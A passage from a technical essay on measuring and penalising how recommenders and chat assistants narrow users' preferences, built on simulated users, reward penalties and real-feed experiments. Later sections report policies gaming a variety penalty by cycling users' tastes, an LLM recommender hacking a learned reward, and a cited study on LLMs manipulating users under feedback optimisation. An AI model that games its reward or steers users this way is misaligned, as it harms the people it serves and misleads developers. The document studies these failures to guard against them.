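The models' poor judgement of comments also matters because an assistant can reduce entrenchment by offering counterarguments that people take seriously. If simulated users respond to different arguments than real users do, the test can't distinguish an assistant that would persuade people from one they would ignore.

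If simulated users drift away from how real people behave, the later rounds of a test would be the least reliable, and those rounds matter most for a harm that takes months to develop. A developer could survey real users of the current system every few weeks and restart the simulated users from their answers. That isn't possible for a new system, which has no users to survey.

### Users who are too easy to please

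Simulated users also have to hold conversations and browse lists, and they tend to be more cooperative than people. The difference between how simulated users and real people respond to the same system is called the sim-to-real gap. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* using τ-bench, a set of customer-service tests. In each test, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight or return an order, and an AI agent has to help.

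In one study, 451 people played the customer on 165 tasks, and 31 language models then played the customer on the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. Each simulator's score, from 0 to 100, is the average of six parts. Four cover behaviour: the style of the messages, how much information the customer gives at once, how the customer handles uncertainty, and how the customer reacts when things go wrong. The other two cover how often the agent succeeds and how the customer rates it afterwards.

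For each behaviour, if M is the rate among simulated customers and H the rate among people, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. These scores compare group averages, so a simulator could get a perfect score without resembling any particular person.

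The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while groups of people compared with one another in the same way scored 92.7. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators.

The simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details at once and stay polite when the agent made mistakes. Zhou and colleagues call this "easy mode". The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with real people and on up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Simulated customers also gave generous ratings. GPT-5.1 overestimated, by 55% of the rating scale, how human-like people found the agent.

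In a small trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on these findings asked GPT-5-mini for more realism. Some of its behaviours moved closer to people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The automatic scoring was also unreliable. τ-bench scores the agent as succeeding or failing based on the final state of a database. People judged as successful 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check. A measure of narrowing could differ from people's judgement just as much, so a developer should check both the measure and the simulated users against real people.

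These conversations were short, and nobody's preferences were supposed to change, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about narrowing. Still, a customer who goes along with an agent's mistakes would probably also go along with an assistant's narrow suggestions, and the developer would mistake her acceptance for a preference. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

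Recommender simulators have a similar weakness. Two of them, Agent4Rec and SimUSER, have an activity setting that is supposed to control only how long a user keeps browsing. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed this setting from low to high for simulated users while keeping their tastes the same. Each user saw 20 films or CDs, four to a page, with the best matches first.

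The active simulated users picked more items that didn't fit their profiles, yet reported much higher satisfaction. In the film test with Agent4Rec, when half the list consisted of good matches, average satisfaction was 3.18 for inactive users and 7.44 for active ones. When only one item in ten was a good match, the averages were 3.06 and 6.51. Active users with mostly bad recommendations were therefore about twice as satisfied as inactive users with much better ones. Among real people, by contrast, more active users gave lower ratings on average. The rank correlation between activity and average rating was −0.37 for films but only −0.07 for CDs.

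Kim and colleagues call this trait interference. It could easily hide narrowing, because very active simulated users would accept things they don't like, and their varied histories would make the recommender appear to broaden their tastes. Trait interference may also have affected Feng and colleagues' test of escape from filter bubbles, because they set their explorers to the highest activity level.

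Kim and colleagues reduced the interference by calculating from a user's real history how well a page usually matches her tastes, then telling the language model whether the current page meets that standard before it simulates her decision to continue or stop. Developers can look for other cases of interference by changing one trait at a time and checking whether anything changes that should have stayed the same.

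### Two rules that fit the same clicks

A simulator that fits all the existing data can still be wrong about a new policy. Two transition rules may predict the same clicks under the old policy but different preferences under the new one. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more click data from the old policy won't solve it.

Mere exposure moves a listener's preferences towards the feed, and hedonic adaptation towards her own baseline. If the feed matches that baseline, Curmei and colleagues' equations for the two effects are identical.

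Suppose the listener's preferences are 80% folk and 20% jazz when the log begins. The service shows her a mix of 60% folk and 40% jazz, and her preferences move a tenth of the way towards that mix at each step. One developer concludes that she is growing to like what she hears, while another concludes that she is returning to normal after a folk phase. Each builds a simulator on that conclusion, and both simulators match her clicks perfectly. The company then considers a new policy of showing her only folk.

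| | Mere exposure | Adaptation to a 60% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Folk share at the start | 80% | 80% |
| After 10 steps of the mixed feed | 67% | 67% |
| After 10 more steps of only folk | 88% | 62% |
| Preference entropy at the end | 0.36 | 0.66 |

One simulator predicts severe narrowing, and the other predicts almost no effect. Data from another million similar listeners wouldn't show which is right if they all had the same mixed feed.

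Varying the feed would distinguish mere exposure from adaptation. If the service had given the user only jazz for five steps after the mixed feed, mere exposure would have brought her folk share down to 40%, while adaptation would have left it at 64%. The service only has to show some people, at random, something different from what it would normally choose, so it doesn't have to test the policy that worries the developer.

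Boredom can cause the same problem. In one environment in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, a user's interest in a topic grows with every item, even while boredom lowers her ratings. Suppose a listener's interest in folk rises from 4.0 to 4.5 over five albums, while boredom lowers her rating by one point. Her logged ratings would fall from 4.0 to 3.5, and a developer could reasonably conclude that her taste for folk is fading. The developer could see that it had grown only after she took a break from folk.

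Identification is harder on real services because they rarely show people what they predict people won't like, so their logs contain little about how people would respond to it. An experiment by Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, shows what such logs can miss. Between 1 and 5 a.m., a short-video platform showed a random group of users more videos of celebrities encouraging them to go to sleep. During the campaign week, late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

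Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. Because these users rarely saw it, they had few chances to show an interest, and the recommender kept showing them little of it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender continued to show them similar videos afterwards. A simulator built from logs recorded before the campaign would have had very little information about this demand. It would also have missed the lasting effect if it didn't retrain the recommender during the run.

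The campaign might instead have given people a new taste for celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues present evidence that the demand already existed, including differences between users who had previously seen more and less of this content. A test for narrowing has to distinguish whether the platform had been narrowing people's exposure to videos they already wanted or the campaign changed what they wanted.

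Surveys can help check simulated users against real people. On the film site MovieLens, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, randomised which films the site recommended to each person and asked people what they expected of films they hadn't seen. The recommendations changed those expectations, and the expectations helped explain what people then watched. This result, which clicks alone could not have shown, supports user models in which people learn what they would enjoy.

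### Experiments on real feeds

Randomised experiments on real feeds show how people respond to a change of policy. This makes them the best data for calibrating a simulator, which means adjusting it until it reproduces the experiments' results. Several recent experiments are large enough to be useful, but none was designed to measure how broad each person's preferences are.

The largest experiment, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), followed 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received every update. People with the updated version watched more and relied more on recommendations. Their viewing shifted from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little change for niche titles.

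A simulator of a video service should reproduce all of this, including the small effect on niche titles. But the result describes viewing across all subscribers, so it doesn't show whether individuals watched a wider range of titles. Other evidence on variety is mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which some recommenders broadened what individuals explored while concentrating demand overall, and others reduced the diversity of people's listening over time.

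Netflix runs such tests regularly, so it could check a simulator against a series of past updates. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports a more limited check. It fits a model of viewers' choices to Netflix data and validates it with an experiment that randomly raised or lowered the share of recommendations from particular categories. The model predicts that completely random recommendations, which Netflix has not deployed, would cut engagement by 16% and hardly increase the variety of what people watch. The experiment only partly supports this prediction, because replacing every recommendation is a much bigger change than adjusting a few categories.

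The most informative result on opinions comes from an experiment on X. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered these posts and added others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the experiment.

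People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of attitudes to political issues and current events. They were also more likely to follow conservative activists. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in either respect. Neither switch affected affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one.

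A simple mere-exposure rule can't reproduce this asymmetry, because if opinions follow the feed, switching the algorithm off should undo the effect of switching it on. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect persists because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, and posts from these accounts still appear in the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had tried the algorithm than for people who had never switched. A simulated user of a social network therefore needs a list of followed accounts as well as opinions.

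A developer could fit the simulator to the people who switched the algorithm on and see whether it predicts the result for those who switched it off. This test would be demanding but imperfect, because the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may have differed in ways that no survey recorded. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could explain part of the asymmetry.

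Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer experiment around the 2024 US election. For up to six months, a browser extension gave 9,386 people Facebook, Reddit and X feeds with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted constructive posts, and another added news from a range of reliable sources. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, and time on X rose by 0.32. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

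An effect this small would be difficult for a simulator to reproduce. If stances on the five-point scale that Pohl and colleagues used had a standard deviation of about one point, 0.027 standard deviations would be roughly 0.03 points. Four of their six models had an average bias larger than that after three comments. Simulating more users averages out random errors but not bias. The bias would cancel in a comparison between two policies only if it were the same under both, and a developer can't assume it is.

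A simulator also has to reproduce experiments in which the intervention had little effect. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes experiments on Facebook and Instagram that showed people either fewer posts from politically like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts, and their attitudes did not become less polarised. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) manipulated video recommendations for nearly 9,000 people to create filter bubbles and found limited effects.

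Developers should calibrate simulators to experiments that found an effect and experiments that found none, and keep some of each aside for testing. Testing only against experiments that found no effect would rule out a simulator whose users believe whatever their feeds contain, but not one whose users never change their minds. The latter would fail to reproduce the shift on X.

### What short experiments leave unknown

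According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants in the experiments by Liu and colleagues watched videos for an average of 23 minutes. That is long enough to test whether a few one-sided videos change someone's mind, but people spend years on a service, and the experiments couldn't test whether a year of such videos would have an effect.

Even the longer experiments are consistent with very different long-term outcomes. In the experiment on X, political attitudes had shifted by 0.12 standard deviations after seven weeks. If the shift continued at the same pace, it would reach about 0.9 after a year, which would be very large, but if people had already finished adjusting, it would stay at 0.12. A simulator built on either assumption would match the experiment.

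Stray and colleagues think their experiment probably captured the full effect on its participants, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm over about three months. That may be true of time spent on a service, but tastes and beliefs could take longer to adjust, particularly if narrowing happens because people gradually stop looking for certain things.

Experiments on a small share of users also don't show what happens when everyone gets the new policy. Friends' posts would change, and creators would start making whatever the new ranking favours. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to strengthen their result, but if a policy narrows people, the effects might equally strengthen the harm. A simulator can include these effects, but an experiment that changes only a few people's feeds provides no data for calibrating them.

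A company that already withholds updates from a small group of users could fill part of this gap fairly cheaply. It could keep that group on the old version for a year, occasionally show the same varied list to them and to users who have the updates, and measure how widely each person chooses from it.

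## Training the system against the measured narrowing

Once a developer has simulated users who behave reasonably like real people, they can train the system on those users and subtract a penalty from its reward when the users' preferences narrow. Carroll and colleagues worked out most of this procedure in 2022, for recommenders that change what their users want. Their penalty doesn't specifically target narrowing, but a developer can add a term that does.

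### How the training works

The method starts from logs of the lists people saw and the items they picked. It has four steps:

1. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over her next preferences. A choice model, which the developer has to supply, turns this into a probability for each item on her next list. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit what people picked, so the network learns a transition rule that nobody has written down.
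2. The new policy produces a list for a simulated user. The network predicts her choice, the simulator adds the list and the choice to her history, and the next round begins. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of how her preferences would develop.
3. Two more networks supply a comparison. One works backwards from a user's later choices to the preferences she started with, and the other predicts how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.
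4. The simulator scores each choice, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.

The scoring requires a view on which changes in preferences are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues list a few changes they are prepared to trust, which they call safe shifts, and penalise departures from them instead of trying to define harmful changes. One candidate, which they describe as very crude, is no change at all. The other is whatever change a random recommender would have produced, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would know how people's tastes would develop if people could see and absorb the whole catalogue, and they use random lists as an approximation.

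Let xₜ describe the item the user picks at step t, uₜ her preferences at that point, u₀ her initial preferences, and nₜ the preferences she would have had by then with a random recommender. Multiplying an item's description by a set of preferences gives the engagement a person with those preferences would get from it. The reward at each step is

xₜ·uₜ + a(xₜ·u₀) + b(xₜ·nₜ)

so the policy earns most from items that suit the user now, would have suited her at the start, and would have suited her after the same time with random lists.

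This formula works as a penalty, even though all its terms are added. Suppose the developer starts with ordinary engagement, xₜ·uₜ, and for each of the two alternatives subtracts c times the amount by which the item suits her current preferences better than that alternative. The result is (1 − 2c)(xₜ·uₜ) + c(xₜ·u₀) + c(xₜ·nₜ), which is the same formula up to a constant factor. Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight, which corresponds to a c of one third.

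### Users who are worth steering

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on a second simulation, which stood in for real people, so that they could check the results against users' true preferences. The networks received only the lists and choices from this simulation, as they would with real logs.

Preferences and items were both directions on a circle, and engagement was the cosine of the angle between them. An item in exactly the user's direction scored 1, and one in the opposite direction scored −1. Users started at around 130 degrees. Their choices were partly random, but less so near 80 degrees and even less so near 270. Predictable users pick the items they like best more often, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving users to 270 degrees. When the lists were random, users drifted towards 80 degrees.

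The users' transition rule came from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. At each step, the simulated users leaned towards preferences that their feed seemed likely to satisfy, while giving their existing ones a lot of weight. Curmei and colleagues object that the paper doesn't discuss whether this theory applies to people using recommenders. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a setting in which the system benefits from steering users, and that this may not be true of real services.

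The logs contained 10,000 sessions of ten steps each, 7,500 of them for training. The recommender could choose among six kinds of list, each centred on a different direction.

### What the penalty achieved

Carroll and colleagues first trained policies directly on the users who stood in for real people. They call this oracle training, and it would be unsafe with real users. They then repeated the training on the learned model alone. The table gives total scores per session, calculated with the users' true preferences.

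| Training | Policy | Engagement | Fit with initial preferences | Fit with preferences under random lists | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Considers only the next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Oracle | Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Oracle | Considers only the next choice, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Oracle | Plans ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
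| Learned model | Plans ahead, no penalty | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Learned model | Plans ahead, penalty | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Without a penalty, the policy that planned ahead got the most engagement by moving users towards 270 degrees. The items they ended up choosing would have matched their earlier preferences poorly. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both references. The policy that planned ahead had the worst sum without the penalty and the best with it, presumably because avoiding a gradual change also takes planning.

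Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this loss slight, but it is 30%, which few companies would readily accept. The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised policy was trained to maximise that sum. More usefully, the last row shows that a policy trained only on the learned model scored 15.52 with the true users, almost as much as one trained on them directly.

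### Where the learned model went wrong

In practice, a developer would have only the learned model's estimates of these scores. The model estimated a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalised policy trained in simulation, when the true sum was 3.36. It estimated 15.15 for the penalised policy, when the true sum was 15.52. It ranked the two policies correctly but understated the difference between them by about a third.

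Nearly all of the error on the unpenalised policy was in one column. The model's estimate of the fit with preferences under random lists was 1.48, but the true value was −1.83. The estimate implied that people were getting items that would have suited them reasonably well had the recommender not influenced them, when those items would have suited them badly. Carroll and colleagues found that their networks were generally worse at predicting what a user would have wanted under a policy she never had than at making other predictions. Every comparison with a reference policy depends on such a prediction. The error also made the harmful policy look better than it was, so a company that released anything scoring above 7 would have released it.

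The logs were also unusually well suited to estimating what random lists would do. In half the sessions, the old system had picked lists at random from a large set. In the other half, it had used the random recommender's own list 80% of the time. A real service has far less data of this kind, so its estimates could easily be worse.

Carroll and colleagues also tested a misspecified choice model by giving the network wrong figures for how predictably people choose in different parts of the circle. Its estimates of preferences got worse as the figures became more wrong, but they stayed nearly as good as those of an exact calculation that knew the true transition rule. Predictions of users' choices also got worse. Since real services can observe choices, a developer could pick the better of two choice models by checking which one predicts choices more accurately.

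That result is encouraging, but the test covered only the estimates, and nobody trained a penalised policy with the wrong choice model. The incentive to steer people in this setting came from the figures that were wrong, so a policy could have learned to put its safeguards against steering in the wrong place.

### Why this doesn't penalise narrowing

The reward does not include breadth. Suppose a listener's preferences are 70% folk and 30% jazz, and a year of random lists would shift them to 60% folk and 40% jazz. One service plays her only folk, which moves her to 90% folk. Another plays 60% folk and 40% jazz, which moves her to the same 60/40 split that random lists would. The table shows the score for an average album at the end of the year, assuming that her engagement with an album equals her preference for its genre.

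| | Only folk | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with current preferences | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Fit with initial preferences | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Fit with preferences under random lists | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Sum | 2.20 | 1.58 |
| Preference entropy | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The folk-only service does better on all three scores, so no positive weights would make the mixed one preferable. The added terms measure whether each album suits the person she was or would have been, and a folk album always does. They would stop a recommender from turning her into a metal fan, the kind of harm Carroll and colleagues had in mind, but it could still play her nothing but folk.

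### A penalty for lost breadth

To penalise narrowing, the developer can subtract a weight times the entropy shortfall against a reference:

xₜ·uₜ − w · max(0, H(refₜ) − H(uₜ))

Here H is preference entropy, refₜ is the preferences the same simulated user would have had at step t under the reference policy, and w is the weight. With random lists as the reference, the folk-only service has a shortfall of 0.35 nats and the mixed one has none. The folk-only service scores 0.38 higher on engagement, so training will favor the mixed service if w is above about 1.1.

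This penalty doesn't apply to a service that broadens someone's tastes, however far it moves them. It does apply to a service that keeps a listener at 90% folk when the reference policy would have brought her down to 60%, so it covers entrenchment. But replacing 90% folk with 90% jazz incurs no extra penalty, so the developer should keep at least one of the original terms alongside the new one.

Several details affect whether it works:

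- The simulator should calculate the shortfall for each user before averaging. Otherwise a listener who gains 0.3 nats will cancel out one who loses 0.3.
- The two runs for each user should share the same random numbers, or the reference should be an average over many runs. The formula counts only shortfalls, so chance differences would otherwise produce a penalty even for the reference policy itself.
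- The simulator should measure entropy after the item has changed the user. If it measures entropy beforehand, a recommender that considers only its next reward can't affect the penalty and will ignore it.
- If users don't influence one another, the developer can run the reference policy once and store the results, because they don't depend on the policy in training.

Chat assistants can have a similar incentive to change their users, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies this problem in language models. For an assistant, the developer could replace preference entropy with R, the fraction of the Bayesian shift that a user makes when she sees new evidence, and use the same model with its memory switched off as the reference. The penalty would be w times the amount by which R falls below its value in the reference run.

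### A penalty needs users who can change

If the simulated users' tastes are fixed, the shortfall is always zero and the penalty does nothing. This is easy to see for entropy, but other penalties that look as if they should work can also have no effect.

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that never recommends harmful items. Users who turn down its recommendations look for something themselves, however, and sometimes choose something harmful. The policy's reward is the probability of a click minus a weight times the probability of a harmful choice. Chee and colleagues prove that if users' tastes are fixed, this penalty leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight, because the policy that gets the most clicks also leads to the fewest harmful choices.

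They then let tastes change, and the penalty now mattered. Each item a user consumed pulled her tastes towards it, while her original tastes pulled them back, which combines mere exposure with adaptation. In a test with 100 users and 100 science fiction films, where "harmful" meant the most severe parental rating, the policy that allowed for changing tastes led to a harmful choice 3.7% of the time, compared with 5.4% for a policy that treated tastes as fixed. The first policy also got more clicks, 81% compared with 75%. Training and scoring used the same transition rule, so the figures show what the method can do if that rule is right.

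Chee and colleagues also warn against a natural shortcut, which is to find the best policy for users' current tastes, work out how it would change those tastes, find the best policy for the new tastes, and so on. Each round treats tastes as fixed, so the weight on harm has no effect, and the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy overall. A team that regularly retrains its recommender on updated simulated users could make this mistake without noticing.

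### Recommenders trained against repetition

Other researchers have trained recommenders in simulation for variety, mostly by making simulated users leave when they get bored. The closest precedent for the breadth penalty comes from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*. They started from a method called MOPO, which learns a user model from logs and reduces the reward wherever that model is uncertain. This is sensible in robotics, but in a recommender it favours whatever the logs contain most of, so popular categories become more dominant. Gao and colleagues added another term:

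r − λ₁U + λ₂(H − ln n)

Here r is the predicted engagement, U is the uncertainty, n is the number of items, and H is the entropy of what the old system showed next after the same few items. A random recommender would have an entropy of ln n, so the last bracket is the negative of the amount by which the old system's entropy falls short of that.

The formula looks almost the same as the breadth penalty, but it measures the shortfall in the old system's recommendations. If the old system nearly always gave people a fourth football video after they had watched three, that situation has low entropy and the reward drops. The new policy can prevent the drop by avoiding such situations, but it learns to do this only if it plans ahead. The calculation includes neither the user's preferences nor the variety of the new policy's own recommendations.

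For the test, Gao and colleagues built simulated users from 1,411 people who had watched all 3,327 videos in a collection, so the simulator had a real response to every recommendation. They trained the policy on other logs, without access to this simulator. A session ended after 30 rounds, or earlier if the recommender repeated a category within four rounds.

| Method | Total reward | Rounds | Reward per round | Share of videos from dominant categories |
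|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned user model, no penalty | 12.0 | 15.6 | 0.77 | 36.2% |
| The same, reweighted to correct for what the logs over-represent | 12.8 | 16.7 | 0.77 | 21.5% |
| Uncertainty penalty (MOPO) | 11.4 | 12.8 | 0.89 | 47.9% |
| Uncertainty and entropy penalties | 20.5 | 26.7 | 0.77 | 37.9% |

The entropy penalty nearly doubled the total reward compared with MOPO, entirely because users stayed longer. It also reduced the share of videos from the categories that had dominated the logs. But that share was no lower than with no penalties, so most of the reduction came from reversing an increase that the uncertainty penalty had caused. The policy had clearly learned to avoid repeating a category within a few rounds. When Gao and colleagues made the users more tolerant of repetition, other methods could do better.

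Some evidence supports the rule that repetition drives people away. In logs from a video service and from Last.fm, people who had a more repetitive day were generally less likely to return the next day than equally active people who had a more varied one. This is a correlation, and people who are losing interest in a service may also stop exploring it. The simulated users' tastes never changed, so the experiment concerns exposure and boredom and can't show whether the policy kept anyone's preferences broad.

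Choosing the weight is also a problem. The best value of λ₂ was 5 for this collection and 0.05 for another set of short videos from the same company, so a weight that works on one service may be a hundred times too large for another. Gao and colleagues also appear to have tuned the weights in the test environments. If so, the test was not completely independent of the method.

Later systems follow the same pattern. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (Shu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) kept the entropy term and added a version computed from randomly chosen earlier items instead of the most recent ones. On the second video collection, total reward was 14.1 with both terms and 11.3 with neither. The paper reports rewards and session lengths but no separate measure of variety.

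In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Peng and Wang (2026) had a language model choose the categories and a reinforcement learning policy choose the videos within them. Their simulator shortened a session whenever consecutive lists repeated a category. The new system's sessions lasted 17.2 rounds out of a possible 20, compared with 14.4 for a standard method. Xia and colleagues interpret longer sessions as a sign of more diverse recommendations, which is true by construction in their simulator, but they used the same rule to train the system and to evaluate it. They examined variety directly for only one user, over three rounds.

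Developers can learn the boredom rule from logs instead of writing it by hand. *CIRS* (2022) trains a recommender on a user model that separates how much someone likes an item from how tired they are of similar ones. This makes the rule easier to defend, but the developer still has to check that the separation holds under a policy the logs don't cover.

### When the reward causes the narrowing

It's worth checking whether the reward itself is the problem before adding a penalty. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to recommend Amazon beauty products. The reward came from a fixed model, trained on purchase histories, that scored how well each product suited each shopper. When the fixed model ranked the products itself, 3,407 different products came first for at least one of 15,750 shoppers. The language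 model trained on its scores recommended far fewer different products.

| Reward used in training | Products ranked first for at least one shopper | Shoppers whose next purchase was in their top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 1,317 | 8.5% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.4% |
| Full score, with a tenfold stronger pull towards the starting point | 847 | 8.4% |
| Only the product's average score over all shoppers | 32 | 3.2% |
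| Full score minus that average | 1,830 | 8.1% |

Some products score well with nearly every shopper, and the language model probably found it easier to learn to recommend those than to learn who likes what. Subtracting each product's average score leaves only the part that depends on the individual. This more than doubled the number of different products at the top, with a small loss of accuracy.

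Developers often penalize a language model for departing from its starting point during reinforcement learning, to prevent side effects. The third row shows that a tenfold increase in this penalty made almost no difference. A much stronger penalty might have helped, but it would also have limited what the model could learn.

Li and colleagues measured homogenisation, and their shoppers' preferences never changed, so the study doesn't show that any individual's list became narrower. But as in the other systems, the reward came from a learned model of users that scored the policy's choices. A developer who sees exposure shrink during training could wrongly conclude that the simulated users wanted this.

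### How a policy can game the penalty

Once variety is part of the reward, training will favor whatever raises the measured variety most easily. This can go wrong, as in Curmei and colleagues' example of a recommender that does well on both engagement and diversity by shifting people's preferences.

The point of comparison is the softmax recommender, which shows each item with a probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is the user's expected rating. A high β gives the user mostly her favourites, and a β of 0 gives her random lists. For users whose tastes don't change, a softmax provably has the highest entropy among all ways of recommending from a fixed set of items with a given minimum average rating. Any recommender that offers a static user more variety than a softmax must therefore give her items she likes less on average.

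The rival policy, which they call a recommender with momentum, is a softmax with one restriction:

P(v) ∝ e^(β v·uₜ) if v·(uₜ − uₜ₋₁) > 0, and P(v) = 0 otherwise

Here v is an item, and uₜ and uₜ₋₁ are the recommender's latest two estimates of the user's preferences. The recommender considers only items in the direction her preferences have just moved. If a listener has drifted from folk towards country, it stops offering anything on the folk side and offers country and whatever lies beyond it. Under the mere-exposure rule, these items move her preferences further in the same direction.

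In Curmei and colleagues' simulation, users ended up circling through the catalogue. At each moment they got items close to their current tastes, so ratings were high. Over the whole run they passed through many kinds of item, so entropy was also high. The momentum recommender beat softmax on both measures. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that ratings stay the same whatever the recommender does. When the simulated users' tastes were fixed, the momentum recommender did worse than softmax, as the theorem implies.

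This trick can fool a developer who measures variety over a whole year to avoid misjudging a service that alternates between genres. Suppose a listener's preferences are 85% folk and 5% each for jazz, soul and metal. A steady service plays genres in those proportions all year. A cycling service shifts her 85% preference to a new genre each quarter and always plays genres in proportion to her current tastes.

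| | Steady service | Cycling service |
|---|---|---|
| Average engagement | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Entropy of what she hears over the year | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Entropy of her preferences at any one time | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Average fit with her initial preferences | 0.73 | 0.25 |

The cycling service looks like a pure improvement on engagement and yearly variety. Preference entropy, measured at each step, does not improve, because the user's tastes are always as narrow as before. Only the fit with her initial preferences shows that the service has been replacing her tastes four times a year.

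Preference entropy also has a loophole. Its weights add up to 1, so it doesn't measure how much the user cares overall. If a run of disappointing recommendations leaves a listener equally indifferent to folk and jazz, her entropy is at its maximum. Users under the operant conditioning rule sometimes lost nearly all interest, so a policy could learn to cause this. Doing so would lower the engagement term, but with a large enough w, the gain in entropy could outweigh that loss. The developer should also record the overall strength of preferences and treat a drop in it as a failure.

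### Testing on users the policy hasn't met

The most useful safeguard is to test the trained policy on a user model that played no part in training. Gao and colleagues held back some of the data, which checks whether the policy works on responses that weren't in its training logs. But if the simulated users in the test follow the same behavioral rule as those in training, this check can't show that the policy depends on that rule. Carroll and colleagues came closer to an independent test by training on a learned model and testing on users with a different, hidden transition rule, although the learned model had been fitted to those users' logs.

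A policy that broadens users under one transition rule can narrow them under another. Suppose a policy trains on mere-exposure users with a rate of 0.1 and learns that the quickest way to broaden a listener at 90% folk is to play her only jazz for six steps. This brings her to 48% folk and raises her entropy from 0.33 to 0.69. If the listener instead tires of what she hears at the same rate, the same six steps bring her to 95% folk and lower her entropy to 0.21.

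Every such test should include users with fixed tastes. They would immediately show that the momentum recommender relies on changing people's tastes, because its advantage over softmax disappears when it can't. A gain that disappears with these users isn't necessarily bad, since a policy may help people whose tastes can grow. But because the gain comes from changing users, someone should check what their tastes become.

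It also helps to keep one measure out of training and use it only for the final test. If the reward uses preference entropy, the final test could offer users the same varied list before and after a year with the system and record what they choose. A policy that has kept users' tastes broad should do well on both measures, so one that does well only on entropy may have exploited a quirk of the formula.

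A developer can also train on several user models at once, calculating the shortfall under each and subtracting w times the largest. The policy would then be penalised for playing only folk, because of the mere-exposure users, or only jazz, because of the users who tire of what they hear, so it would have to find a mixture that suits both. The drawback is that the most extreme model has the most influence. If the set includes users whose preferences move halfway towards every album they hear, almost any personalised list will produce a large shortfall. With random lists as the reference, training will then push the service towards random recommendations for everyone.

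## Whether the user model can settle what counts as harm

There is a serious objection to training a system against narrowing in simulated users:

1. The penalty depends on how the simulated users change.
2. How they change depends on the transition rule.
3. The available data usually fit several transition rules, since rules that predict the same clicks under an old policy can disagree about a new one.
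4. Whoever picks the rule therefore decides which policies the training punishes.

The third step could stop being true if a company randomly varied what people see. The company could then reject some of the rules, and its developers would have fewer to choose from. But they would still have to decide which of the predicted changes are bad, and they couldn't settle that with more data.

### Facts about change and judgements about harm

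Two developers might agree that a year of using a music service will raise the share of folk in a listener's listening from 60% to 86%, but disagree about whether this harms her, because one thinks she has lost something and the other thinks she has found the music she loves. That disagreement is about values. If they agreed that losing breadth is bad but disagreed about whether the service causes it, they would be disagreeing about facts. A penalty combines both kinds of assumption in a single number, which makes it easy to mistake one for the other.

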